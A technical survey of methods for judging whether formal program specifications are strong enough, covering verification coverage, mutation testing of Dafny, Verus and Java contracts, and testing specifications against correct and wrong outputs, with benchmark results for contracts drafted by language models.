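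Execution coverage is even harder to interpret if the verifier runs out of time. Castaño, Braberman and colleagues (2017), in *Verification Coverage*, give the example of a loop that counts to a million, followed by "assert false". A verifier that stops before the loop ends has explored most of the program's statements but has not reached the assertion, which every complete run violates. They therefore count a statement as covered only if the verifier explored it as part of a run that could finish without violating the property. Computing this exactly often took several times as long as the original verification, so they used sample runs to compute a lower bound instead.

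### Functions that the system lacks

Changing parts of a system can't reveal a part that should exist but doesn't. Suppose the five-state device should also keep its acknowledgment off after a power failure, but the designer forgot this and built a model in which the power never fails. Every formula begins with "if the power is on", so none describes what happens after a failure. Flipping "ack" in each of the five states still makes some formula fail, so coverage is 100%. Chockler and colleagues observed that the designer often writes the specification too, so the same omission is likely to occur in both.

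*A Coverage Analysis for Safety Property Lists* (Claessen, 2007) describes a partial remedy that needs no implementation. The analysis takes only the list of properties and searches for forgotten cases, in which the properties leave an output unconstrained at some moment. For the device above, it would find that "ack" could be either on or off at a step when the power is off. The specification writer would then notice that the properties cover only normal operation. Some outputs should be free, such as the data lines when there is no transfer, so the analysis lets the writer mark intended gaps and reports only the others.

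This analysis can find situations that the system never enters, but only if the signals that describe them are in the specification's vocabulary. Without a signal for power, no combination of signals can represent a power failure, and the same is true of a harm left out of the model of an AI system. The analysis also detects only missing constraints, not incorrect ones. If the properties require an acknowledgment one step after a request but the customer needed it after two, the output is fully determined and the analysis finds no gap.

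## Mutation testing of program contracts

Mutation testing dates from the 1970s, when programmers began using it to judge test suites. They make a small change to a working program, such as turning a plus into a minus, and check whether any test fails. If every test still passes, the suite would also have missed that mistake. For verified programs, a deductive verifier takes the place of the tests, much as a model checker does when engineers measure the coverage of a circuit:

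1. Start from code that meets its contract.
2. Change one operator, constant, variable or statement, and leave the contract alone.
3. Run the verifier on the changed copy, the mutant.
4. If verification fails, the mutant is killed. If it succeeds, the mutant survives, and someone should find out why.

For example, "r is at least every element" is too weak a contract for a function that returns the maximum of a list. This program meets it for any nonempty list a:

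```
r := a[0];  i := 1;
while i < length of a
    invariant 1 ≤ i ≤ length of a
    invariant r is at least each of the first i elements
{
    if a[i] > r { r := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
}
```

The verifier needs the two invariants because it can't try every possible number of repetitions. A loop invariant is a statement that is true whenever the program is about to test the loop's condition. The verifier proves that each repetition preserves the invariant, then uses the invariant to prove the postcondition.

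Four small changes to this program have four different outcomes:

| Change | Result for [5, 3, 7] | Verification | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| a[i] > r becomes a[i] < r | 3 | fails | the contract forbids 3 |
| r := a[i] becomes r := a[i] + 1 | 8 | succeeds | the contract is too weak |
| a[i] > r becomes a[i] ≥ r | 7 | succeeds | the change makes no difference |
| i := 1 becomes i := 0 | 7 | fails | an invariant no longer fits |

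The mutant that returns 8 exposes the missing clause, "r is in the list". Once the programmer adds this clause to the contract, and a matching invariant that r is one of the first i elements, that mutant fails. The mutant with ≥ is equivalent to the original, so no stronger postcondition could kill it. The two programs take different branches only when a[i] equals r, and assigning a[i] to r then changes nothing.

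### When the invariants cause the failure

The mutant that starts at i = 0 first compares the first element with itself, then continues as before and returns the right answer for every list. Verification fails only because the first invariant requires i to be at least 1, so the mutant is counted as a detected fault even though the program is still correct.

A more serious error occurs when an invariant hides a gap in the contract. Suppose the programmer wrote the invariant that r is one of the first i elements but forgot the corresponding clause in the contract. The mutant that returns 8 breaks the invariant, so verification fails and the contract looks strong. But the same mutant verifies if that invariant is deleted.

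The verifier's error message usually identifies the statement that the tool couldn't prove. If that statement is an invariant, the programmer can run the mutant on a few inputs and check the outputs against the postcondition. For [5, 3, 7], the output 8 satisfies "r is at least every element", so the contract did not kill this mutant.

### What surviving mutants turn out to be

In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) describe a tool that runs this procedure on Dafny programs, using 40 kinds of change. They took 30 of these from mutation tools for other languages. For the other ten, they read 1,475 commits with messages that suggested a bug fix, from 112 public Dafny projects, and reversed the repairs that recurred. One such change swaps two arguments in a function call.

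The tool made 118,458 mutants of 794 programs. The verifier killed 76,517 of them and accepted 30,459, and most of the rest were not valid programs. On average, a program's specifications killed 82% of its valid mutants. Pooling the valid mutants from all programs gives a lower figure, 72%, because programs with many mutants count for more.

Most of the survivors, 19,424, were in functions and methods without postconditions, where survival is unsurprising. That left 11,035 in code that did have postconditions. Amaral and colleagues picked 24 files at random and inspected all 284 such survivors in them:

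| Finding | Mutants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| pointed to a weak contract | 77 | 27% |
| equivalent to the original | 157 | 55% |
| unclear | 50 | 18% |

The 77 mutants came from five weak specifications. One guaranteed that inserting a value into a search tree produced a valid search tree, but not that the tree contained the value. Another had the gap that Lahiri reported in the contract for common elements, so a mutant that never adds anything to the result still verifies.

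The inspection took one person eight hours, or about 1.7 minutes per mutant. At that rate, inspecting all 11,035 would take about 310 hours, nearly eight working weeks, and more than half of the mutants would be equivalent. The files were short, averaging 50 lines, and a mutant in a larger system would probably take longer to understand.

An engineer can save some of this work by repairing each gap as soon as it appears and running the tool again. One of the five weak specifications accounted for 27 survivors, and strengthening it eliminated them all. Amaral and colleagues recommend checking each new component during development, so that only a few survivors need attention at a time. The computer time is modest by comparison, averaging 22 minutes per program.

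### Equivalent mutants

No tool can recognize every equivalent mutant. For any program P, we can write a function of n that runs P for n steps and returns 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. A mutant that changes the 1 to 0 always returns 0, so it is equivalent to the original exactly if P never stops. A tool that could always recognize equivalence could decide whether any program eventually stops, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

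Showing that two programs differ is often much easier, because one input is enough. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) runs the original program and each surviving mutant on the same inputs, up to 200 per method. If the outputs differ, the mutant is not equivalent, and the contract must allow both outputs because the verifier has accepted both programs.

One example is a function that counts the rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its contract requires only that the result be at least 0. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original function returns 462. A mutant that always returns 0 also verifies, because the contract allows both answers.

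Silva and colleagues applied this technique to 3,910 methods from two benchmarks. Of these, 3,323 had contracts that allowed more than one output for some input, and the tool found a concrete example for 3,055 of them without human help. Human annotators had labeled 19 of the 3,323 contracts as strong.

A contract can correctly allow several outputs. If a value occurs twice in a list, for example, a function that looks for its position may reasonably return either position. Allowing more than one output shows that a contract is too weak only if the task has a single right answer. Otherwise, someone has to check the requirement.

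It also helps to make fewer mutants. Silva and colleagues selected 12 kinds of change that produced only 23% of the mutants on a sample of 491 methods but could still expose every contract that the full set had exposed. Replacing the whole function body with default values, such as 0 or an empty list, was alone enough to expose 73% of those contracts.

The share of mutants killed was a poor guide to a contract's strength when the tool could neither prove the contract strong nor find an example showing it was weak. Of 324 such contracts, 72 were strong, but 61 of those scored below 100% because of equivalent mutants. Another 21 scored 100% even though they allowed more than one output.

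### Using tests to sort the survivors

A project's existing tests can do some of the sorting. At the University of Waterloo, Ji and Xu, in *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, start from the observation that the code, the specification and the tests all derive from the same requirements, often through different people. If a mutant verifies but fails a test, it can't be equivalent, and the specification is missing something that the tests check. Their tool, FAST, therefore runs each mutant through both the verifier and the tests:

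| Verification | Tests | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | fail | the specification has an accidental gap |
| succeeds | pass, and cover the change | the specification leaves this open on purpose |
| succeeds | pass, but don't cover the change | unclear, so a person has to look |
| fails | pass | the tests have a gap, or an invariant no longer fits |
| fails | fail | usually a fault that both detect |

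Even the last case can hide a gap in the specification, because a broken invariant may be the only reason that verification fails.

Ji and Xu first applied FAST to the smart contracts of the Diem Payment Network, a digital currency project. They changed the code at 404 places and also tried combinations of changes. Sixteen mutants survived verification, and 13 of them revealed real omissions in the specification. Tests caught eight of those 13, four of them only after the project had improved its test setup, and the researchers found the other five by hand. Of the other three mutants, one was equivalent to the original code and two changed behavior that the specification deliberately left open.

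One omission was a security hole. The payment code adds 1 to an account's sequence number after each transaction, so that nobody can resubmit an old transaction. A mutant that added 0 still verified, because no clause required the number to increase. A unit test failed, and the project added the missing clause.

Trying every change was impractical for Amazon's s2n-tls library, which had 6,772 places to change and took tens of minutes to verify. For this library, FAST adapts a technique from fuzzing, which tests software with many random inputs and keeps the promising ones for further variation. FAST keeps a mutant that fails verification if it produces fewer errors than its parent or a new kind of error, and then changes it again.

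In one case, the original code used "or" to turn a flag on. FAST first tried "and", which failed verification but produced new errors, so it then tried "exclusive or". This version passed verification, even though it turns the flag off if the flag is already on.

FAST found 348 survivors in 72 hours. Ji and Xu examined 22 of them and judged 21 to be blind spots in the specification. But they prioritized mutants that failed tests, so the share of blind spots among all 348 may be lower. Six of the 21 passed every test. One of the six reversed a check that a pointer was present, so the program would crash if it reached that line without one.

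### Changing the specification instead of the code

Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IronSpec*, leave the program alone and change its specification. The method is close to vacuity detection. For a postcondition, it works as follows:

1. Make one small change, such as replacing ≤ with <.
2. Discard the result if it is equivalent to the original or weaker, since the code is then certain to satisfy it.
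3. Discard it if the change has made the specification vacuous.
4. Run the full proof again. If it succeeds, the program meets a requirement that the original specification did not contain.

For a precondition, the tool looks for changes in the opposite direction, which accept more inputs.

Specifications are shorter than programs, so they produce fewer mutants to check. A verifier can often prove that one formula implies another, so the tool can filter out many useless mutants. Where one surviving mutant is stricter than another, the tool reports only the stricter one. Goldweber and colleagues tested 14 specifications, including those of six real systems, and had 61 survivors to inspect. In 13 cases, the specification was intentionally weaker than the code.

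The method can miss a clause that is absent from the contract. In "r is at least every element", for example, a tool could replace "at least" with "greater than", "equal to", "at most", "less than" or "different from". The correct program violates all of these versions on [5, 3, 7], so the tool reports nothing. Mutating the code instead exposes the missing clause.

Extra loop invariants can also keep mutation testing from detecting a weak contract. Goldweber and colleagues deliberately weakened a sorting contract and checked it with a correct program, but no mutants survived. They attributed this to additional loop invariants that made the proof fail.

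IronSpec includes two other tools, and neither needs a finished program. The sanity checker reads a contract without running a verifier. It gives its most serious warnings if the postconditions leave out all of the input or all of the output, and milder ones if they leave out only part. A sorting contract that only requires the output to be in order would get a serious warning because it never mentions the input.

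A specification-testing proof proves a small theorem about particular inputs and outputs. For example, an engineer might try to prove that the sorting contract rejects [42, 500] as an output for [42, 1, 500]. If the proof fails, the engineer next tries to prove that the contract accepts this output, which would give a definite counterexample.

The three tools led Goldweber and colleagues to ten faults in the six real systems:

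| Source of the first clue | System | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| sanity checker | TrueSat, a logic solver | 2 |
| sanity checker | Eth2.0, a specification for the Ethereum blockchain | 1 |
| sanity checker | an encryption library from Amazon Web Services | 2 |
| specification-testing proofs | QBFT, a consensus protocol for blockchains | 3 |
| changed specifications | a protocol for Ethereum validators | 1 |
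| changed specifications | daisy-nfsd, a file server | 1 |

The encryption library's contract allowed an encryption function that returned a single zero byte for every message. The file server's specification allowed two of its operations to return an error every time.

The faults in QBFT were harder to see because they canceled each other out. The protocol is supposed to work even if some participants are malicious, so its specification includes a model of what an attacker can do. One fault made the attacker too weak by preventing it from forwarding certain signed data it had received. The other two constrained the contents of new blocks so loosely that a block could carry the signatures of honest participants who had never signed it. The safety proof succeeded as long as all three faults were present. When the researchers corrected the first, the proof failed, and they constructed a run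 that violated safety.

Finding and confirming the fault in the file server took one to two hours, most of it spent understanding the system. For the two largest specifications, writing a full set of specification-testing proofs took up to several days.

### Do small planted changes resemble real faults?

Mutation testing of test suites relies on two assumptions: programmers mostly make small mistakes, and tests that catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones. The second assumption is known as the coupling effect.

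Ji and Xu found mixed evidence for the coupling effect in verified code. In Diem, combining two changes revealed nothing new. In s2n-tls, nine of the 348 survivors contained changes in more than one place. One of these survivors altered a function that checks that a block of memory is valid before clearing it. The first change altered how the program interpreted the result of the check, and the second swapped what it did on success and on failure. Either change alone made verification fail, but together they disabled the check, and the program verified.

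Amaral and colleagues' results suggest that standard mutants are somewhat too easy to kill. Among valid mutants, specifications killed 73% of those made with standard changes borrowed from other tools, but only 67% of those modeled on repairs in Dafny projects. A score based only on the standard changes would overstate the specifications' strength.

Whether a mutant is realistic matters less when it survives than when it is killed. No programmer would replace a whole function body with "return 0" by accident, but if that mutant verifies and its output is wrong, the contract is too weak. A high mutation score is harder to interpret, because the tool may not have generated the mutant that would have exposed a weakness. This is how 21 of Silva and colleagues' contracts could score 100% and still allow several outputs.

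Some benchmarks therefore add faults that simple rules would not produce. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) describes the usual mutants as limited in variety and in their coupling to real faults, and adds others written by a language model. It keeps only mutants that fail the program's original tests. This removes equivalent mutants, but also every fault that the tests miss, which are the faults a contract would be most useful for catching.

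*SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of repairs to real software, reports that its specifications rejected 25,163 of 25,457 mutants (about 99%). It treats this figure as a bound on how tight the specifications are, not as a measure of whether they are correct. It also tests the specifications against deliberately wrong programs.

### Scoring contracts written by language models

Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, introduced FormalBench, which uses mutants to score contracts written by language models. A model receives one of 700 correct Java programs and adds a contract and loop invariants. OpenJML, a deductive verifier for Java, then checks whether the program meets them. To measure how much the contract requires, the benchmark makes mutants of the program and counts the share that OpenJML does not accept. The models tested are now old:

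| Model and prompt | Programs that verified | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, task split into steps | 16.6% | 89.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, task split into steps | 15.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o, task split into steps | 15.0% | 86.4% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 10.6% | 97.2% |
| GPT-3.5, basic prompt | 6.9% | 62.3% |
| CodeLlama 34B, basic prompt | 0.1% | 100% |

The scores for killed mutants cover only contracts that the original program satisfied. CodeLlama's perfect score therefore comes from about one contract out of 700. The other models' scores also cover only a minority of programs, mostly ones without loops, for which contracts are easier to write.

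FormalBench counts a mutant as killed whenever OpenJML returns anything other than success, including when it can't reach a conclusion. MutDafny, by contrast, leaves timeouts out of its score. FormalBench also counts a mutant as killed if it breaks an invariant, even if the contract would allow its output. Because the language model writes both the invariants and the contract, detailed invariants can raise the score of a weak contract.

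Equivalent mutants were a minor problem because FormalBench uses a tool that removes many common kinds. Le-Cong and colleagues inspected the 232 remaining mutants of 20 programs and found only three that were equivalent.

They also compared the scores with human judgment on 20 contracts. The eight that annotators considered complete killed 91% of mutants on average, and the 12 incomplete ones killed 77%. The incomplete contracts' scores had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so some scored as high as complete ones. The measure is therefore better suited to comparing models over many contracts than to deciding whether one contract is good enough.

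Mutating the code can also fail to reveal an overly narrow precondition. One successful contract printed in the paper is for a function that returns the larger of two integers. Its postcondition is exactly right, but its precondition requires both numbers to be at least 0, even though the code also works for negative numbers. Replacing the comparison in the code with any other either makes no difference or gives a wrong answer for some pair of positive numbers. The contract therefore kills all the non-equivalent mutants of this kind, but a program that returned 0 whenever an input was negative would also meet it. Mutating the precondition, as IronSpec does, would expose the gap. The code still verifies if "a ≥ 0" becomes "a ≤ 0", which shows that it handles inputs the contract excludes.

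## Testing a specification against right and wrong outputs

An engineer who knows that 8 is the wrong maximum for [5, 3, 7] can check directly whether a contract accepts it, without needing a mutant that returns 8. If the contract accepts 8, it is too weak. This check needs no finished program, loop invariants or correctness proof, so it works even before anyone has written the function.

### Four kinds of test

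A faithful contract accepts valid inputs and correct outputs, and rejects invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, therefore sort tests into four groups. Their example is a function that searches a sorted array for a number k. It should return the first position of k, counting from 0, or −1 if k does not occur. Each of these tests exposes a different faulty contract:

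| Test | A faithful contract | Faulty contract that the test exposes | The fault makes the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid input: [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 20 | accepts it | the precondition allows no repeated elements | too weak |
| invalid input: [3, 2, 3], k = 2 | rejects it | the precondition checks only the array's length | too strong |
| correct output: −1 for the first array, k = 24 | accepts it | the postcondition never allows −1 | too strong |
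| wrong output: 3 for the first array, k = 20 | rejects it | the postcondition allows any position of k | too weak |

Checking contracts against valid inputs and wrong outputs detects those that are too weak, including the two vacuous extremes. An always-false precondition rejects the valid inputs, and an always-true postcondition accepts the wrong outputs. Ordinary software tests pair valid inputs with correct outputs, so an always-true postcondition would pass all of them.

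A contract that accepts [3, 2, 3] as input is too strong because it requires the function to work on unsorted arrays. Binary search relies on sorted order, so a correct implementation would fail to verify.

### Turning a contract into a program

A verifier can reason about a contract that cannot be run as written. The search contract, for example, requires every element before the result to differ from k. For a particular array, a loop can check those elements one by one. The exec_spec feature in Verus translates some contracts into ordinary Rust code in this way.

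The original feature handled only simple data types and statements about one variable at a time. Agarwal and colleagues extended it to sets, maps and other collections, and to statements about several variables with limited ranges. For each test, their evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the contract accepts or rejects it. If Verus can prove neither, the evaluator runs the translated contract. This second step settled a large share of the tests on outputs for the two best models' contracts.

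*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar translator, Post2Exe, for a benchmark of 1,006 programming-contest problems. It converted 85% of the postconditions, and people reviewed the rest by hand. Those included statements such as "there is a number x for which…" with no limit on x, where a loop might search forever.

A coding agent had drafted most of these contracts, and human experts had already reviewed them. The tests and the extra review still found 60 postconditions that accepted wrong outputs, about 6% of the benchmark. One was for a function that returns the first and last positions of a number, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The postcondition did not require each position to be at least −1, so it accepted [−9, −8].

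### Proving one case at a time

A verifier can also test a contract that is hard to run, as in IronSpec's specification-testing proofs. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) replaces the body of a Dafny function with code that fixes one input and assigns one output. If Dafny verifies this program, the contract accepts that output for that input.

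Lahiri applied the method to the contract for finding the common elements of two arrays, which experts had labeled "strong". For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the right result is [4, 5], and Dafny verified it. Dafny rejected [6], which occurs in only one of the arrays, but verified [4], although the 5 is missing. Lahiri's tool makes up to five wrong outputs per test by slightly changing the right one, and the score is the share of wrong outputs that the contract rejects, which was 0.6 for this contract.

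A rejection in this method is only a failed proof, and Dafny can fail to prove a true statement. Lahiri still considers a rejection strong evidence, because Dafny has just proved the same statement about the correct output and only one value has changed. But Dafny must first prove the statement for the correct output, and the tool achieved this for only 64 of 153 contracts. Some of the others failed because the tool's parser is simple, and others needed proofs that Dafny doesn't find by itself. For example, to prove that a number is not prime, Dafny has to find a divisor.

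The tests can be wrong too. A few contracts failed because someone had copied a test incorrectly. One of these tests gave the cube of 5 as 25.

In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) test a contract by calling the function and asserting what it should return. Dafny ignores the body of a called function, so it can prove the assertion only if the contract forces that result. For example, if a test searches [1, 4, 4, 6] for 3 and asserts that the result is −1, a successful proof shows that the contract allows no other result for this input, including ones nobody thought to try.

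They also write assertions that should fail. If a search may return any position of 4 in this array, Dafny should not be able to prove that the result is 1, because 2 is also correct. If it can, the contract is too strong. Language models wrote 110 contracts for this study. Four were not equivalent to an expert's version, and Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four after tests of this kind.

In a proof assistant, even a single case can be hard to prove. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Its framework, Coins, covers 164 small Python tasks, with an average of 756 correct outputs and exactly 10 wrong ones per task. A specification passes if the model proves that the specification accepts every correct output and cannot prove that it accepts any wrong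 one.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest share of specifications that passed, at 28.05%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest, at 1.22%. But Gemini could prove all the correct cases for only 30.49% of expert-written specifications, so a low score on this test can reflect difficult proofs as much as faulty specifications.

Testing on wrong outputs eliminated none of the specifications that had passed on the correct ones. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that such specifications are usually precise. However, the model tried to prove that a specification accepts a wrong output only when it had already judged this likely. It never had to prove that a specification rejects a wrong output, so a specification passed if the model missed a gap in it.

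### Searching for an output that should fail

Feng and Sergey (2026), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, first tried symbolic tests in Lean, but a budget that covered dozens of tests in Dafny covered only three or four in Lean. They switched to property-based testing, in which a tool generates many values, checks a stated property on each and reports any that violate it. They used this method, which programmers normally apply to code, to find bugs in contracts.

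One tool starts from an input and its correct output. It checks that the precondition accepts the input and that the postcondition accepts the output. Then it generates other outputs and checks whether the postcondition also accepts any of them.

Completely random outputs rarely reveal flaws in a specification. One task is to write a number in binary between two copies of "db", so that 0 becomes "db0db". A random string almost never starts and ends with "db", and the specification correctly rejects any that doesn't. Feng and Sergey therefore make small changes to the correct output, such as replacing one character or adding 1 to a number. This quickly produced "db/db", which the specification wrongly accepted. The specification turns each character into a digit by subtracting the character code of "0". The code of "/" is one lower, but subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below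 zero, so "/" also counts as 0.

They tested 188 contracts from VERINA and 104 from CLEVER, another benchmark of Lean programming tasks. Thirteen of the VERINA contracts and 18 of the CLEVER contracts were too weak, about 10% overall. Both benchmark teams acknowledged the faults. Researchers treat these published contracts as correct when they evaluate language models, so less carefully checked contracts may well have more faults.

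One of the VERINA contracts has nearly the same gap as the contract that accepted [−9, −8]. The function should return the last position of a number, or −1 if the number is absent, but the contract accepted −2. Faria and colleagues found the gap again in a Dafny contract that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for a simple search. In each case the author used −1 to mean "not found" and forgot to exclude the other negative numbers. Feng and Sergey advise specification writers to state the allowed range of every output.

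### Wrong outputs from programming contests

Verus-SpecGym is a larger test of whether language models can write faithful contracts. Its 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. An agent reads a problem in English and writes a precondition and a postcondition. It can run Verus and try its contract on three sample tests, all of which the contract should accept. The contract counts as correct only if it correctly accepts or rejects every test in all four groups. The agent hasn't seen most of these tests.

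The official Codeforces tests contain only valid inputs and correct outputs. The invalid inputs and wrong outputs come from "hacks", in which one competitor tries to break another's program after it has passed the official tests. The attacker proposes an input, and Codeforces checks whether it is valid. If it is, the site runs the program on it, and a checker decides whether the output is correct. A successful hack therefore provides a wrong output from a real program.

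| Model | Right verdict on every test | Right verdict on every valid input and correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The gap between the two columns is the share of contracts that accept every right output but also at least one wrong one. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote such contracts for almost one task in five. The official tests would have passed all of them.

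One task is to split the whole numbers in a range into pairs so that the two numbers in each pair have no common divisor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's contract required only that the two numbers not both be even. For the range from 3 to 6, a hacked program paired 3 with 6 and 4 with 5. The contract accepted this pairing, although 3 divides both 3 and 6.

Another task gives the corner coordinates of several rectangles and guarantees that some point lies in all but at most one of them. The program must find such a point. Both GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro left the guarantee out of their preconditions, so their contracts accept three rectangles that lie apart from one another. No right answer exists for that input, so no program could meet such a contract if its postcondition were faithful.

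Some failures are compilation errors rather than unfaithful contracts. Of GPT-5.3-Codex's 245 failures, 54 were contracts that did not compile, and compilation errors were even more common among the three lowest-scoring models. However, for at least 86% of the tasks, some model wrote a contract that compiled and passed every test, so most tasks are possible in the form the evaluator requires.

The models could often solve the problems whose contracts they got wrong. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex write ordinary Python programs for 187 of the tasks it had failed, and it solved 153 of them. Xie and colleagues report a similar gap for the newer GPT-5.5 on VeriContest, where it scored 97.5% for writing code and 57.2% for writing specifications. VeriContest uses different problems, so the 57.2% doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would beat the models in the table.

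The tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex solved also varied between runs. It scored 57.8%, 55.9% and 56.6% in three runs, but it solved only 35% of the tasks in all three and 76% in at least one. An engineer could use this variation by asking for several contracts for the same requirement and looking for an output that some accept and others reject. At least one of those contracts must be wrong, and the engineer can check whether the requirement allows that output.

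### Asking a language model for a verdict

It would be cheaper to have a language model read the requirement and the contract and judge whether they match. Agarwal and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.3-Codex on the 527 of its own contracts that compiled:

| | Contract passed every test | Contract failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge called it correct | 310 | 49 |
| Judge called it incorrect | 26 | 142 |

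The judge accepted 49 of the 191 contracts that had failed a test, or 26%. Its approval was still informative, because about 36% of all the contracts were faulty, compared with 14% of those it approved. But 14% is high if the judge is the last check before someone relies on a proof.

The 26 contracts that only the judge rejected are harder to interpret, because some may have faults that the tests missed. Wrongful rejections become a bigger part of the problem as the drafts improve, as happened with the GPT-5.2 judge in Zhang and colleagues' study of Lean theorems.

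A failed test is also easier to act on than a judge's opinion. It comes with a specific input and output, so a person who cannot read the contract can still say whether the output is right.

### Choosing the wrong outputs

Small changes to a correct output are good at exposing a missing limit on a number or on the length of a list, but they are less useful when a wrong answer looks quite different from the right one. For example, one Codeforces task gives a list of stick lengths and asks for four sticks that form a rectangle as close to a square as possible. GPT-5.3-Codex's contract required a rectangle, but not the one closest to a square. One of the test lists contains many sticks of length 1 and two each of lengths 9 and 15, and the best answer is 1, 1, 1, 1. Changing one number in that answer gives four sticks that no longer form a rectangle, so the contract rejects them and looks sound.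 A hacked program's answer, 9, 9, 15, 15, exposed the gap because it forms a rectangle but not the best one.

Faulty programs are a better source of wrong outputs than direct changes to correct outputs. Yang and colleagues got their wrong outputs by running mutants of correct programs. Xie and colleagues also had a language model write plausible but flawed programs, and kept those that passed some but not all of the tests. They changed correct outputs directly only when the faulty programs did not supply enough wrong ones.

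A language model can also write the tests itself, from the requirement alone. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, tried this with Alloy, a language for specifying objects and the relations between them. They gave GPT-5 a total of 43 requirements and asked for examples that satisfy each one and examples that violate it. About 96% of the tests were valid. The researchers then ran them on thousands of wrong specifications that students had submitted over the years:

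| Examples of each kind | Wrong specifications that passed (average per requirement) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38.1% |
| 2 | 17.0% |
| 3 | 9.9% |
| 4 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 6.4% |

These figures cover only the requirements for which every test was valid, between 34 and 41 of the 43.

One requirement is that only students can be enrolled in courses. In this model, a person can be a professor, a student, both or neither. The most common mistake among the students who wrote the specification was to say that no professor is enrolled in a course. That version still accepts an enrolled student who is not a professor and rejects an enrolled professor who is not a student, so it passes both tests. To expose the mistake, a test needs an enrolled person who is both a professor and a student, or neither.

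GPT-5's invalid tests often came from misreading the requirements. Another requirement says that a professor cannot teach colleagues, where "colleagues" means professors who teach a course together. In all three runs, GPT-5 took the word to mean all other professors, as many students had. If the model that drafts the specification misreads the word in the same way, its specification will pass the tests. Using a different model to write the tests may not help, because it could make the same mistake. A person who knows what the requirement means has to check some of the examples, though a picture of who teaches whom is easier to check than a formula.

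### When several answers are right

Some requirements allow several outputs; for example, a search may be allowed to return any position of k. If a test suite recorded only the answer 1 for k = 20 in the array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], it would treat 3 as wrong and report a faithful contract as too weak. Changing the contract to satisfy the test would then make it too strong.

In Verus-SpecGym, 92 of the 581 problems have several correct outputs for some input. Agarwal and colleagues can still test contracts for these problems because Codeforces has a checker for each one, which tests whether an output is correct without comparing it to a single recorded answer. Few other projects have such checkers. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), 61 of VeriContest's 1,007 problems need a checker, and those 61 have no test suites.

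For a small example, the specification's author can list the correct answers. Faria and colleagues' test for a search with duplicates asserts that the result is 1 or 2. Feng and Sergey suggest a more general approach, in which the author defines when two outputs are equally good and the tool would report a contract only if it accepts two outputs that are not. In the partition step of quicksort, small elements go to the left and large ones to the right, and the order within each side doesn't matter. The author could therefore count two outputs as equally good if they have the same elements on each side. But this definition is another specification and can also be wrong.

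### Inputs that no test covers

A postcondition that lists the tested inputs with their correct outputs and allows any output for all other inputs would pass every test. Hidden tests make it hard to write such a postcondition on purpose, but an ordinary one can still be too weak on some untested inputs. Proving that only one output is possible for a given input doesn't rule this out, because the proof covers only that input.

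Agarwal and colleagues estimated how their results would have changed with fewer tests. For most groups of tests, a few dozen would have caught nearly all the contracts that failed the full set. The group of correct outputs needed more, about 50 to 75 for some models. More tests of the same kind would therefore add little. But the estimate covers only faults that at least one existing test exposes, so it doesn't measure how many faults the full set misses.

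Some gaps in a test suite come from how people collected the tests. A typical task in Verus-SpecGym has 97 valid inputs but only 12 invalid ones, because hacks are the only source of invalid inputs. Codeforces cuts off very long tests when it displays them, so Agarwal and colleagues had to discard those. The search problem allows arrays of up to 200,000 elements. If a precondition mistakenly stopped at 100,000, only tests with very long arrays could reveal the error.

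## How often AI-drafted specifications pass the verifier but say too little

A verifier can compare a drafted contract with a trusted one, if one exists, on every input, including very long arrays that no test reaches. Wang and colleagues did this for contracts that language models wrote for Rust functions, and combined the comparison with tests and a vacuity check. Their benchmark has 762 tasks, each with a working function and a reference contract that Verus accepts. They ran 18 combinations of model, prompt and tool on every task, which produced 13,716 files, each meant to contain the function, a drafted contract and a proof. The five models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, were already old when the study appeared in October 2026.

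Verus accepted 7,134 of the files, about half. The researchers examined 7,081 of these and excluded the rest, which no longer contained an executable version of the function.

### Three checks on accepted contracts

Write P and Q for the drafted precondition and postcondition, and P₀ and Q₀ for those of the reference. The vacuity check needs no reference. It asks Verus to prove either of two statements:

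P ≡ false, or Q ≡ true.

In words, P is always false or Q is always true.

The comparison asks Verus to prove four implications:

| Implication | Meaning | If it is false, the draft may |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ ⇒ P | the draft allows every input that the reference allows | leave some inputs unconstrained |
| Q ⇒ Q₀ | the draft allows only outputs that the reference allows | permit extra outputs |
| P ⇒ P₀ | the draft allows only inputs that the reference allows | cover extra inputs |
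| Q₀ ⇒ Q | the draft allows every output that the reference allows | forbid some outputs |

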